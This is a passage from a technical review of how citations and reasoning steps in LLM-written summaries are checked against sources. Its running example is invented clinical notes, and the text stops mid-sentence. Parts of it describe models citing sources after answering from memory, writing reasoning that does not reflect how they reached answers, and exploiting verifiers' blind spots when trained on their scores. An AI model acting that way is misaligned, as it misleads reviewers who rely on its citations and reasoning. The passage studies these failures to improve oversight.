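Every other citation scores 1. A summary's recall is the average score of its sentences, and its precision is the average score of its citations. The invented summary below has one missing citation and one unnecessary one.

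| Sentence | Cited notes | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor started a 74-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation on apixaban. | 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 and 1 |
| Her heart rate had settled by Monday evening. | 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| The nurse saw no bleeding on Tuesday night. | none | 0 | – |

Recall is 2/3, or 67%, and precision is 3/4, or 75%. The first sentence needs both of its notes for support. For the second, note 2 is enough and note 3 doesn't mention the heart rate, so note 3 is irrelevant. The third sentence is grounded in note 3 but scores 0 because it has no citation. Recall thus mixes coverage with support. A correct sentence that only lacks a citation gets the same score as a cited sentence with a wrong dose, which could harm someone.

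The precision rule also scores partial support incorrectly. Suppose a cardiology letter records both the diagnosis and the prescription, and the first sentence cites that letter and note 2. Note 2 supports only the prescription, and the letter supports the whole sentence on its own, so note 2 scores 0, just as a note about the patient's diet would. Gao and colleagues had human annotators give credit for partial support, which helps explain why the automatic scores matched theirs less well on precision (a kappa of 0.525) than on recall (0.698).

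A system can also score well on these measures without being useful. An answer that copies the first retrieved passage and cites it gets almost perfect citation scores, so ALCE also measures fluency and correctness. Gao and colleagues also tried generating four answers and keeping the one with the best automatic recall. On ASQA, this raised automatic recall from 75.3% to 83.9%, but recall as judged by people rose only from 74.7% to 79.3%. Nearly half of the automatic gain came from choosing answers that the entailment model scored too highly. On a second dataset, most of the gain also appeared in people's judgments.

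The models in those tests are obsolete, but the measures are still in use. *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), for example, adapts them to sources that aren't only text.

### Exact quotes that don't prove the claim

A stricter kind of citation includes the exact words of the source. A program can then search the source for the quoted string, with a few rules for capital letters, symbols and ellipses. A match proves that the words are there, but not that they support the claim. "No bleeding or bruising seen this shift" is an exact quote from note 3, but it doesn't support "no bleeding since starting apixaban". The shorter quote "No bleeding or bruising seen" also matches exactly, and looks like better evidence because it leaves out "this shift".

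Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, measured how often quotes support clinical claims. They had a language model write 222 questions, each based on a subsection of one of four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Fourteen models answered the questions. For each question, they all received the same guideline sections and were told to follow every claim with a short quote copied word for word.

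The evaluation then checked each claim in three steps. The claim needed a citation directly after it, and the quote had to match the cited section. An LLM judge, deepseek-v4-flash, then received only the question, the claim and its matching quotes. It labelled the claim fully supported if the quotes supported every point, partially supported if they supported some, not supported if they supported none, or contradicted. The final label was the majority of three verdicts.

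The table shows the percentage of each model's claims that passed each stage, for six of the fourteen models. The last column also counts claims whose missing evidence the judge later found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a matching quote | Quotes fully support it | Supported after further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 100.0 | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
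| gpt-5.4 | 99.8 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
| gemini-3.8-flash | 100.0 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| claude-opus-5 | 98.0 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| kimi-k3 | 98.5 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| claude-haiku-4.5 | 74.8 | 56.5 | 24.9 | 38.6 |

Most of the models can copy text accurately, so string matching does little to help a reviewer decide which of their claims to doubt. Three smaller models did much worse at citing and copying, partly because of formatting. Claude Haiku 4.5, for instance, often built quotes into its sentences, and many of those sentences then no longer counted as claims.

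### Partial support and overstatement

Of the 645 claims that Claude Opus 5 backed with a matching quote, the judge rated 244 fully supported, 399 partially supported, 2 not supported and none contradicted. Zhang and colleagues sorted the shortfalls into four types. One type is the unsupported addition, a detail that the quote doesn't contain. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about low-dose aspirin "started from 12 weeks' gestation", but its quote gave the dose and purpose without the starting time.

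The other three types are forms of overstatement. The claim can make a recommendation stronger than the source does ("must" for "should"), extend it to more people (all patients instead of only those with diabetes), or present an association as a cause.

Additions account for most of the difference between models. They affected 54% of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims and 19% of gpt-5.4's, while overstatements affected about 8% and 5%. Someone correcting the summary can fix an addition with a second quote if the source contains the detail, and the judge found such evidence for 316 of Claude Opus 5's 347 additions. Fixing an overstatement means changing the claim itself, because the claim is wrong.

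The 37.1% figure therefore describes Claude Opus 5's choice of quotes. It doesn't mean that 63% of its claims were ungrounded, because the same judge found that the sections the model had read supported at least 85% of its claims. Claude Opus 5 also wrote more long sentences, which need more evidence, but it still scored below gpt-5.4 on sentences of similar length. When Zhang and colleagues changed the prompt to require that quotes support every point, most models improved to varying degrees, but a gap remained.

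The judge's labels seem fairly reliable. On 70 cases, its kappa was 0.858 and 0.810 with two of the paper's authors, whose kappa with each other was 0.853. Agreement with two other LLM judges was lower, at 0.788 and 0.647. A bigger concern is that the judge was given only the quotes, so it couldn't detect a misleading cut like the missing "this shift", and the support rates may be too high as a result. The questions were also easier than real ones, because the guidelines were guaranteed to contain an answer.

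### Training a model to cite: sui-1

Training a model to cite its source requires examples, but few summaries come with sentence-level citations. In *sui-1*, Droste, Harries and colleagues (2026) generated such examples to train a 24-billion-parameter model. It writes summaries in which a tag after each claim points to a source sentence.

Their pipeline gives every sentence in a document an eight-character code calculated from its text, so that the model can't guess a citation by counting sentences. A larger commercial model, the teacher, then writes a summary under 16 to 18 rules, including one that a citation tag must directly follow the claim it supports. For documents over 30,000 tokens, the teacher summarizes chunks of about 15,000 tokens and merges the results, keeping the tags. The sources are mostly German and include many parliamentary papers. About 10% of the training examples ask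 for information that the document lacks, such as the effect of a trade agreement on car emissions.

A program then checks that every tag exists in the source, and 95.2% of summaries passed. Other filters remove summaries with incoherent reasoning, generic filler, long stretches without a citation, or tags bunched together. The filters left 22,152 training examples. None of the filters the paper describes compares a claim with the sentence it cites, so a summary that attached a real tag to the wrong claim could pass them all.

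The evaluation has the same gap. An LLM judge answered yes-or-no questions about each summary, and the table gives the share of summaries that passed. The base model is the one Droste and colleagues started from.

| Criterion | Base model | sui-1 | Larger commercial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No facts beyond the source | 0.905 | 0.905 | 0.958 |
| Covers the main points | 0.126 | 0.600 | 0.705 |
| Follows the format rules | 0.137 | 0.895 | 0.926 |
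| Follows the user's instruction | 0.389 | 0.832 | 0.874 |

Training greatly improved format and coverage of the main points but left the score for factual accuracy unchanged. The unchanged score is slightly encouraging, because a summary that covers more points makes more claims that could be wrong. But the score is for the summary as a whole, so these results don't show how often a tagged sentence supports its claim.

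The scores are also imprecise. The paper describes 225 test examples, but every score is a multiple of 1/95 (0.905 is 86/95), which suggests that the judge scored only 95. The margin of error on 0.905 would then be about 6 percentage points. *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization* (Yuan and Zhang, 2025) gives another reason for caution. Its LLM judge gave five summarizers near-perfect faithfulness scores, between 4.96 and 4.99, while people gave them between 3.98 and 4.42. People also saw a clear difference between two systems that the judge rated almost equally.

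### Citations attached after the fact

None of these measures shows whether a model used the passage it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, call a citation faithful only if the passage was among the documents the model received, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. They call it post-rationalization when a model answers from memory and then looks for a document that agrees. For example, a model that already knows Berlin is the capital of Germany can cite a document that says so without relying on it.

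Some systems are designed to add citations after the answer is written. Gao and colleagues had ChatGPT answer questions from memory, then attached the most similar passage to each sentence. On ASQA, citation recall was 26.7%, compared with 73.6% when ChatGPT had the passages and cited them itself. But citations added later don't always score so badly. In *A Library of LLM Intrinsics for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), a model with 8 billion parameters received finished answers from much larger models, without their citations, and added its own. Its citations had F1 scores of 59.8 on one model's answers and 61.0 on another's, compared with 59.7 and 62.3 for the original citations. The small model took no part in writing the answers, so its citations can't record what the larger models used, and good support scores are therefore no evidence that a model relied on the cited sources.

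Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalization in Command R+, a model trained to give cited answers. They took a short phrase, such as "Emperor penguin", for which the model had cited a document, added it to the end of another document, and asked the question again. If the model now cited that other document for the phrase, they concluded that the model was matching words. Among cases where the phrase reappeared in the answer, the model cited the altered document 12% of the time when it was random, 57% when it was relevant but previously uncited, and 55% when the model had already cited it for something else.

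The paper's abstract says that up to 57% of citations lack faithfulness, which goes beyond the evidence. The 57% is the share of altered documents cited in one condition, and the experiment doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are post-rationalized. A relevant document with the answer added may also look like real evidence, and the model may have used it. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model reaches its answer. The low rate for random documents suggests that the model wasn't simply matching words, but the experiment shows that the model often cites a passage that merely contains the right phrase.

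### Removing passages and looking inside the model

A more direct test of reliance is to remove a passage and see whether the model would still write the same thing. Doing this for every sentence of a long record is expensive, so *ContextCite* (2024) estimates the effects from a smaller number of random removals. *AttriBoT* (2024) describes the procedure, which has three steps:

1. Split the source into pieces, such as sentences, and choose random sets of pieces to remove.
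2. For each set, give the model what remains and record how the probability of its original response changes, on a log-odds scale.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts this change from which pieces are missing. Each piece's weight is its score.

The fitting method sets most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few pieces matter. In one example, 32 removals were enough for a text of 98 sentences.

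Removing random sets of pieces also handles repetition better than removing one piece at a time. Suppose a pharmacy list repeats the apixaban dose from note 2. Removing either one alone changes little because the other remains, so neither seems to matter. If each piece has an even chance of removal, the dose stays likely whenever note 2 is present, but in only about half of the cases where note 2 is missing. Both note 2 and the list therefore get positive weights.

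A source can score highly without supporting the claim, because the score measures only influence. Note 3 would score highly for "no bleeding since starting apixaban" if the model had misread it. A low score is also ambiguous, because a model that read the dose in note 2 might still have guessed 5 mg without the note. Changing the recorded dose to 2.5 mg, as in the earlier test of verifiers, is a better way to check whether the model used the note. If the summary still gives 5 mg, the model isn't following the note.

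Dassen, Kotula and colleagues (2026), in *FACTUM*, look for signs of bad citations in the model's internal calculations. At each layer, a language model updates its internal state in two ways. Attention brings in information from the text it is reading, and feed-forward networks are thought to supply stored knowledge. At the moment the model writes a citation number, FACTUM calculates four scores:

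- how closely the model's state matches the source text it is attending to;
- how much attention goes to the very first token, which models seem to use when combining information;
- the size of the feed-forward update;
- whether the attention and feed-forward updates point in the same direction, measured as the cosine of the angle between them.

A simple classifier then uses these scores to predict whether the citation is bad. Dassen and colleagues tested it on long reports by two small Llama models, each report based on up to 15 documents. The best AUROC was 0.737, on the 8-billion-parameter model. On that model, the classifier caught 69% of the bad citations, but only a third of the citations it flagged were bad, compared with 19% for random flagging. They report an improvement of up to 37.5% over an earlier method based on internal signals. A much simpler measure, the probability the model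 assigned to its own text, reached an AUROC of 0.670.

An LLM judge, Llama-3.1-70B, assigned the "good" and "bad" labels. Its mean kappa with human assessors was 0.68 on 100 judgments, so some of the classifier's apparent errors may be the judge's. More importantly, the judge labelled only whether the document supports the claim, so a citation that the model added after answering from memory counts as good if the document agrees with the claim. FACTUM therefore uses internal signals to predict support and doesn't measure whether the model relied on the document.

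Dassen and colleagues found that good citations came with larger feed-forward updates, meaning the model used more stored knowledge. They suggest that the model's memory was confirming what it read. But the same pattern would appear if the model already knew the fact and found a document to match it, in which case the citation would support the claim even though the model hadn't relied on the document.

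### Whether reliance matters if the passage supports the claim

A reviewer checking a particular claim doesn't need to know whether the model relied on the cited source. If the summary says the dose is 5 mg twice daily and note 2 gives that dose, the claim is supported however the model arrived at it. Similarly, a human author may remember a fact and then look up a reference for it.

Reliance does matter to anyone predicting how the summarizer will perform on records that nobody checks. A model that writes the usual dose from memory and cites the medication note will be right about most patients. A hospital that checked a hundred such summaries might find every dose supported and conclude that the model takes the doses from the notes. The model would still give the wrong dose for the patient on 2.5 mg, and the citation would make the error look checked. Wallat and colleagues make the related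 argument that medical and legal texts can be so complex that readers can't easily confirm support and have to trust the process instead.

Each answer is right for its own case, but the second has wider consequences because people use summaries to avoid reading every source. A practical compromise is to check whether individual claims are supported, and occasionally test reliance by editing unusual details into a sample of records and checking whether the summaries reflect them.

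### Whether citations help people check

Citations can also make people less careful. Dassen and colleagues cite earlier studies in which citations increased readers' trust, even when the cited text didn't support the claim. They also put a false citation to Shakespeare's sonnets in their own introduction and revealed it only at the end of the paper.

*Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes SVS, an interface that splits a summary into claims, labels each as supported, contradicted or lacking evidence, and links it to highlighted sentences in the sources. In the study, 18 participants used SVS with three layouts: a plain list of documents, a canvas that arranged them by their relation to the summary, and a layout that grouped them by topic. With each layout, they answered ten questions about a summary of a different set of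 60 news articles. The study compared layouts, so it does not show whether the links to evidence help.

Participants got an average of 6.3 of the ten questions right with the list and 8.6 with each of the other layouts. Average time fell from 12.3 minutes with the list to 8.2 with the layout based on the summary. But the links, labels and highlights were the same in all three conditions, so the gains come from the arrangement of the documents.

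The gains were also mostly on questions about relevance, such as which topics the articles covered. Three questions were about grounding: which documents a sentence's label was based on, which claim the sources contradicted, and which claim had no evidence. Layout had no significant overall effect on accuracy for any of these three. The topic layout beat the list by 17 points on finding the contradicted claim, but the p-value was 0.046 and there were dozens of comparisons, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

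To find out whether citations help readers catch unsupported claims, researchers would have to plant such claims in a summary, give it to some readers with citations and to others without, and count how many each group catches. Some of the planted claims should carry a real citation to a passage that nearly supports them, since a citation is most likely to hide those errors. Xu and colleagues didn't include a condition without links.

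## How intermediate reasoning steps are scored against the source

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and systems that summarize long documents often produce several partial summaries first. A verifier can check these intermediate texts too, which is useful because a correct summary can rest on reasoning that the source doesn't support. Suppose a model working from the three invented notes writes:

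1. The patient weighs 80 kg and has normal kidney function, so the standard dose applies.
2. The standard dose of apixaban is 5 mg twice daily.
3. Summary: "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily."

Note 2 supports the summary, so a verifier that reads only the last line will pass it. But none of the notes mentions the patient's weight or kidneys. The same reasoning would give the wrong dose for a patient whose doctor had ordered 2.5 mg.

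### Context faithfulness and process faithfulness

A step can be unfaithful to the source or to the way the model actually reached its answer. Pham, Le and Luu (2026), in *GRACE*, call a step context-faithful if the supplied texts directly support every claim it introduces, or if those claims follow logically from the texts alone. Process faithfulness means that the written reasoning reflects how the model really arrived at its output. Each can fail without the other:

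- **Only process faithfulness fails.** The model writes, "Note 2 orders 5 mg twice daily, so that is the dose." The source supports this step. But the model took the dose from memory and would have written 5 mg whatever note 2 said.
- **Only context faithfulness fails.** The model misreads note 3 as covering the whole stay and writes, "Note 3 shows no bleeding since Monday." That is an accurate account of why it went on to write "no bleeding", but note 3 covers only one night.

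A verifier can detect the misreading of note 3 by comparing the step with the note, but detecting that the dose came from memory takes an experiment, such as editing the source as described earlier. The step verifiers described below score context faithfulness, so a high score doesn't show that the model reasoned the way it wrote.

### Why methods from mathematics transfer badly

Step scoring developed mainly in mathematics. PRM800K, an influential early dataset, contains labels for individual steps in solutions to math problems. Developers use such labels to train process reward models, which score each step of a new solution. Later projects produced the labels automatically, for example by having a model complete a solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reached the correct answer.

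A step that interprets a text, such as the claim that a patient's atrial fibrillation was "new", often can't be checked as definitively as an arithmetic step like 17 × 4 = 68. Automatic labels, which credit a step when the model goes on to reach the right answer, also work less well for text. A model can make an unsupported step and then get the answer from memory, so the step is credited even though it didn't lead to the answer.

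REVEAL, which Jacovi and colleagues published in 2024, is an earlier dataset of reasoning steps in text, labeled by people. Its annotators judged separately whether evidence supported a step and whether the step was logically correct. But as Pham and colleagues point out, the models in REVEAL answered from memory, without a source, and a search program looked for evidence in Wikipedia afterwards. An "unsupported" label may therefore mean that the search failed, and it can't mean that the model misread a source.

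### How GRACE labels steps

GRACE is a set of labelled reasoning traces, the step-by-step texts that models write on the way to an answer. Ten models answered questions from four datasets, producing about 160,000 traces with more than 640,000 steps. Eight were open models with 7 to 35 billion parameters, and the other two were GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Flash. The models received all the source texts in advance and were told to use only those texts and to cite one at each step. MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages, while ReClor and LogiQA contain logic questions from admission and civil service exams.

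To find out what kinds of errors occur, Pham and colleagues had one model, Qwen3.5-27B, criticize steps without giving it a list of categories. It found fault with over 30,000 steps. A program grouped similar criticisms into 138 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into eight error types. Four types make up an "inference" track for the logic questions, and the other four make up a "grounding" track for the Wikipedia questions. The examples below are shortened from the paper.

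| Error type | The source | The model's step |
|---|---|---|
| **Inference** | | |
| Reversed reasoning | A group must be united to influence legislation | Being unable to unite is necessary for influence |
| Wrong argument reading | An alliance fought against Napoleon | Napoleon belonged to the alliance |
| Rule violation | Berto does not go to Canada | Berto goes to Canada |
| Overreaching claim | "Almost all" advances in genetics raise ethical dilemmas | Every advance does |
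| **Grounding** | | |
| Groundedness violation | Doesn't give a film director's place of death | He died in Rome, since the film is Italian |
| Contradiction | The French won the Battle of Borodino | The Russians won |
| Confusion | The Dutch and the Finns have different words for a type of college | Both use the Dutch word |
| Evidence neglect | Says when the Circus Maximus was built | The source doesn't say when |

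The team repeated the whole procedure with Gemma-4-31B as the critic and found the same eight types, but in different proportions. Reversed reasoning made up 26% of inference errors in Qwen's criticisms and 13% in Gemma's, so the categories are more reliable than their frequencies.

The two tracks reflect the choice of questions, and checking a clinical summary would require both. If the source records one night without bleeding, writing that the patient had none during the whole stay is an overreaching claim. Making up the patient's weight is a groundedness violation.

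Three LLM judges, two from the Qwen family and one from the Gemma family, then labelled every step. All three agreed on whether a step was faithful for 79.2% of steps, and on the error type for 62.1%. The training set contains 6,915 traces on which the judges mostly agreed, though the judges may make the same errors.

The test set has human labels for 437 traces, with 2,044 steps. Two annotators labelled each trace independently, and a fifth person settled disagreements after discussing them with both. Cohen's kappa between the annotators was 0.82 for faithfulness and 0.75 for the error type, which is high for a judgement about text. However, the sources are short, with a median length of 128 words on the inference track and 1,562 on the grounding track, much less than most hospital records.

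### Correct answers after unfaithful steps

Of the test traces with at least one unfaithful step, 49.5% still reached the correct answer, so a check of the final answer alone would have passed them.

Pham and colleagues give two examples, which differ in seriousness. In one, Qwen3.5-27B had to name the main airport in the city where a footballer's team is based. The passages didn't say where the club was, so the model added from memory that Bromma is a district of Stockholm and correctly answered Stockholm Arlanda. The added fact is true, but a model that fills gaps from memory will sometimes fill them wrongly.

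The other example concerns a rule that a seller commits fraud by knowingly selling a defective item as sound. A man sells a bicycle while "knowing very little about its condition". Qwen3-8B first wrote that the case fits the rule, then wrote in its next step that the rule requires knowledge of the defect, and chose the correct answer. The unfaithful step did no harm because the model corrected it. The 49.5% includes both kinds of case, and Pham and colleagues don't report how many of each. A step verifier used on real summaries should therefore check whether a later step corrects an error before counting the error against the summary.

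The error rates in the test set are also not typical of ordinary use. Pham and colleagues chose traces on which the LLM judges disagreed, to make the test difficult. This leaves out most plainly faithful traces, and those with obvious errors. Between 29% and 49% of steps were unfaithful, depending on the dataset, but a random sample could give very different figures. The 49.5% figure has the same limitation. It shows that correct answers after unfaithful steps aren't rare, but it isn't an estimate of how often they occur in practice.

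### How well models find unfaithful steps

Pham and colleagues tested models as step verifiers. Each model received the source, the question, the full trace and the list of error types, and labelled every step. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, averaged over the four datasets.

| Verifier | Faithful or unfaithful | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.5 | 72.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.5 | 58.4 |
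| Gemma-4-31B | 77.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 74.6 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.6 | 27.2 |
| Qwen3-8B after training on GRACE | 71.2 | 61.2 |

The comparison probably favours Gemini and GPT because the traces were chosen for disagreement among three LLM judges. At least one judge is wrong wherever they disagree about a step, so this selection lowers the judges' scores. Qwen3.5-27B was one of the judges, and Gemma-4-31B belongs to the same family as another. Training on GRACE helped the small model a great deal, more in naming errors than in finding them. After training, it was better than GPT-5.4 at naming error types but still worse at detecting wrong steps.

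Listing the error types in the prompt also helped. Without the list, Gemma-4-31B's score for finding unfaithful steps fell from 77.5 to 68.8, and Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 74.6 to 68.7. Showing the judge one step at a time, with only the earlier steps for context, had no consistent effect. Gemma's score fell by about 10 points and Qwen's rose by one.

### Training on the step labels

Pham and colleagues also used the labels for training. They trained a small verifier on GRACE to judge whether reasoning steps were faithful. They trained three sizes of Qwen3 to answer the questions, first with a reward only for correct answers and then with an added reward for the share of steps the verifier judged faithful. Two larger models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-4-31B, then scored the faithfulness of the trained models' reasoning. Each cell shows their scores in that order.

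| Parameters | Before training | Answer reward only | Answer and step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion | 67.7 / 68.2 | 63.6 / 64.8 | 74.6 / 74.1 |
| 4 billion | 77.3 / 74.3 | 77.7 / 75.6 | 78.7 / 76.2 |
| 8 billion | 78.3 / 78.4 | 76.1 / 77.5 | 79.1 / 79.8 |

With the answer reward alone, the smallest and largest models gave better answers but their reasoning became less faithful. Adding the step reward reversed this, but the effect was large only for the smallest model. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the step reward added about one point or less over the answer reward alone, and the paper gives no margins of error.

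A more serious problem is that Qwen and Gemma models wrote the labels used to train the small verifier and then judged the result. If those families miss the same errors, the training could have taught the models being trained to exploit this, and the scores would still rise. Human labels on a sample of the new traces would show whether this happened. The gains in answer quality are firmer evidence, because Pham and colleagues measured them against known answers. The step reward raised answer scores by 0.4 to 3.3 points compared with the answer reward alone.

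### PRO-Step: when the model has to search

In GRACE, the model has its sources from the start. A model that searches for its own evidence can go wrong in more ways, for example by looking up the wrong person and then reasoning correctly from the wrong page. Kim, Lee and Kim (2026), in *PRO-Step*, trained a process reward model for this setting:

1. A 7-billion-parameter model answered 2,000 questions 16 times each, alternating between reasoning and searching. This gave 31,728 usable attempts with 109,664 steps.
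2. A larger model, QwQ-32B, labelled each step good or bad and wrote a reason. Its instructions were to call a step bad unless it made a verifiable contribution, and to treat any claim missing from the retrieved documents as a hallucination.
3. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write the reason and then the label. It became the process reward model.

The model may recover from an error with a better search, so later steps can still be correct. The labels therefore include the steps after the first mistake, which earlier methods discarded.

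Kim and colleagues compared their reward model with existing ones by generating 128 attempts per question and using each model's scores to select an answer. The baseline was majority voting, which takes the most common answer regardless of the steps. In the weighted version, each attempt's vote counts in proportion to its lowest step score. The table shows F1 scores for word overlap with the correct answer. VersaPRM is an existing reward model trained on several subjects besides mathematics.

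| Method | PopQA | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 49.2 | 54.6 | 43.9 |
| Votes weighted by VersaPRM | 49.5 | 53.9 | 43.4 |
| Votes weighted by PRO-Step's model | 50.8 | 59.5 | 46.5 |

VersaPRM's scores were thus almost no help here, with a gain of 0.3 points on one dataset and small losses on the others. Results were worse when the reward model just picked the attempt with the highest score. With VersaPRM or a reward model built for mathematics, answers got worse as the number of attempts grew, often falling below majority voting. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the models checking whether reasoning is coherent but not whether the documents support it. With more attempts to choose from, the models are more likely to pick one that is fluent and coherent but made up.

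PRO-Step's own model had its largest lead on HotpotQA, the only one of the three datasets that supplied questions for its training. When it picked a single best attempt, it clearly beat majority voting on HotpotQA but roughly tied with it on the other two, so its advantage on unfamiliar material is modest.

The labels are weakest for reasoning steps, which a summary would depend on most. When Claude Opus 4.7 relabelled 500 steps under the same rules, its kappa with QwQ-32B was 0.82 on final answers, 0.52 on searches and only 0.12 on reasoning steps, where the two models agreed 56% of the time. Kim and colleagues note that pure reasoning steps are uncommon in their data because most steps are searches. But summarizing a patient's record is mostly reading and combining notes.

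QwQ-32B also had the correct answer while it labelled the steps. This makes final answers easy to judge, but it may lead the model to approve a doubtful step because the step leads to that answer. Kim and colleagues criticize earlier methods for a similar fault, scoring steps by whether they lead to the correct answer. A new discharge summary has no correct answer to give the model, so a hospital couldn't copy this part of the method.

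The paper also measures the share of correct answers that came from attempts with a flawed intermediate step. It was 40.3% for a model trained on final answers alone and 26.8% for one whose training also used the step scores. These figures aren't comparable with GRACE's 49.5%, which is the share of flawed traces that end in a correct answer. QwQ-32B judged the steps in this test too, so this result has the same weakness as GRACE's training result.

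### Tracing an error through several stages

A record too long for one pass often goes through several stages. A model summarizes each part, then summarizes the summaries. An unsupported claim in the final text may have entered at any stage, and a check against the original notes shows only that it is unsupported. Metropolitansky and Larson designed VeriTrail to find the stage as well. For each claim in the final summary, it works backwards:

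1. Take the texts that the model used to write the final summary. A language model selects the sentences that bear on the claim. The program looks up each selected sentence by its number, so the model can't invent a quotation.
2. The language model gives a verdict of fully supported, not fully supported or inconclusive.
3. If the claim was supported or inconclusive, move back to the inputs of the texts that contained the evidence. If it wasn't supported, move back to the inputs of every text just checked, in case the search missed something.
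4. Stop on reaching the original source, or after a set number of "not fully supported" verdicts in a row.

If the final verdict is "not fully supported", VeriTrail finds the last round in which the claim was still fully supported. It places the error in the stage that wrote the evidence used in that round.

Suppose a model first summarizes each day's notes about the patient on apixaban and then merges the daily summaries:

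- Monday's summary, from notes 1 and 2: "New atrial fibrillation. Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily."
- Wednesday's summary, from note 3: "No bleeding since starting apixaban."
- Final summary: "Started apixaban 5 mg twice daily for new atrial fibrillation; no bleeding."

VeriTrail checks the claim that the patient had no bleeding after starting apixaban. In the first round it reads the two daily summaries, and Wednesday's fully supports the claim. In the second round it reads note 3, which reports no bleeding "this shift". The shift covers only one night, so the verdict changes to "not fully supported". The last supporting evidence came from Wednesday's summary, so the error entered when the model summarized that day's notes. The merging stage only repeated the error, so better merging instructions wouldn't prevent it.

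If Wednesday's summary had instead read "No bleeding on Tuesday night", the claim would have failed in the first round and again when checked against the notes. Because no stage contained supporting text, VeriTrail would attribute the error to the merging stage.

The intermediate texts can also provide evidence about process faithfulness. Suppose Monday's summary left out the dose, but the final summary still gave 5 mg twice daily. The claim fails in the first round, but if VeriTrail continues to the notes, it finds the order in note 2 and correctly passes the claim. Yet the merging stage never received note 2, so the model must have supplied the dose from memory. A reviewer can detect this from the failed first round, but not from the final verdict alone.

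### How accurate VeriTrail is

Metropolitansky and Larson tested VeriTrail on 734 claims from summaries of 22 books and 560 claims from answers based on 1,479 news articles. They compared it with several other methods. The best of these searched the source for relevant passages and gave them to the same language model, GPT-4o. The table leaves out the few claims that a method judged inconclusive.

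| Method | Catch rate, books | Catch rate, news | False-flag rate, books | False-flag rate, news |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriTrail, stops after one failed round | 86.5% | 89.8% | 17.2% | 23.8% |
| VeriTrail, stops after three in a row | 70.8% | 55.9% | 3.6% | 3.3% |
| Search and GPT-4o | 69.8% | 57.5% | 16.7% | 9.5% |

Stopping early catches more errors but also flags many supported claims, often because the model overlooked a sentence. If three failed rounds are allowed, VeriTrail may find the missing evidence. It then catches about as many errors as the search method and wrongly flags far fewer supported claims.

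Most of this advantage seems to come from using a language model to select the evidence sentence by sentence. When Metropolitansky and Larson kept the backward tracing but replaced that selection with an ordinary similarity search, the macro F1 score fell below that of the plain search method on books but stayed above it on news. Tracing may therefore improve the verdicts for some kinds of material, but its main benefit is locating errors.

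It is uncertain how often VeriTrail names the stage where an error arose, because the annotators labelled only the final claims and the accuracy figures don't measure this. A single wrong intermediate verdict can lead it to name the wrong stage. In one of the paper's error cases, the model judged that a character named Harry was another character's husband because she was eager to see him again. A mistake like that in an intermediate round would make VeriTrail place the error too early in the process. If the intermediate verdicts are all inconclusive, it can't name a stage at all.

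Tracing also requires keeping every intermediate text and a record of the texts used to produce each output. Metropolitansky and Larson found no existing dataset that included both, so they had to generate the higher-level book summaries again. A hospital that buys a summarizer and receives only the finished summaries can check their claims against the patient's medical record, but it can't use VeriTrail to find out which stage to fix.

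## What happens when a model is trained on a verifier's score

A developer can use a verifier's scores to train a model to write summaries that the verifier rates as better supported. Nobody has to label each output, so training can use far more examples. But the verifier's mistakes matter more in training than in checking finished summaries, because the model learns to write whatever the verifier accepts, including the kinds of unsupported claim the verifier tends to miss.

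Most of the experiments below train models to answer questions, and one trains them to choose chess moves. These tasks have right answers, which most of the methods use in the reward. A summary has no single right answer, so the results apply only partly to summarizers.

### How a score becomes a reward

Most of these methods use group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), which researchers introduced in 2024 to train models on mathematics. It works as follows:

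1. The model writes several responses to the same input, often eight.
2. A program gives each response a reward.
3. The program subtracts the group's average reward from each one and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is called the advantage.
4. Training makes the words of responses with a positive advantage more likely and the words of the others less likely. Limits on each update keep the model close to its starting version.

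A verifier that scores every response in a group 0.2 too low does no harm, because the advantages depend only on differences within the group. The damaging errors are those that favour some responses over others. Suppose a model writes eight responses with one unsupported claim each, and the verifier misses 33% of such claims, like the decision models in the second section. If its errors are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of the eight is 1 − 0.67^8, or about 96%. The accepted responses then get the highest advantages, and the model becomes more likely to write similar claims.

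### EvidenceRL's reward

*EvidenceRL* (Tamo, Lu and colleagues, 2026) combined a reward for grounding with one for correct answers. In the medical task, a model read an intensive care patient's record and named five likely heart diagnoses, with its reasoning for each. The researchers removed the record's diagnostic conclusions, so the model had to infer the diagnoses from the findings. In the legal task, the model answered multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam.

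The reward has three parts:

- **Format:** 1 if the program can parse the output, otherwise 0.
- **Correctness:** between 0 and 1. For the medical task, it is the share of the top three diagnoses that closely match one in the patient's billing codes.
- **Grounding:** a score g from an entailment model, between −1 and 1.

To calculate g for a diagnosis, the program gives the entailment model the patient's main complaint and recent history, together with one other section of the record. The entailment model returns the probability that this text entails the diagnosing model's reasoning, minus the probability that the text contradicts it. The program repeats this for each section and sets g to the value furthest from zero.

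With the three invented apixaban notes, note 1 would be the fixed part, so the entailment model would read notes 1 and 2 together, and then notes 1 and 3. It could then confirm the reason for the apixaban, which scoring single notes missed because the evidence is split between notes 1 and 2. But keeping only the strongest value can hide a conflict. If one section supports a statement with a score of 0.85 and another contradicts it with −0.80, g is 0.85, although the average is close to zero.

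The program rescales g to run from 0 to 1 and gives it a weight of 2, while format and correctness each have a weight of 1. The total is

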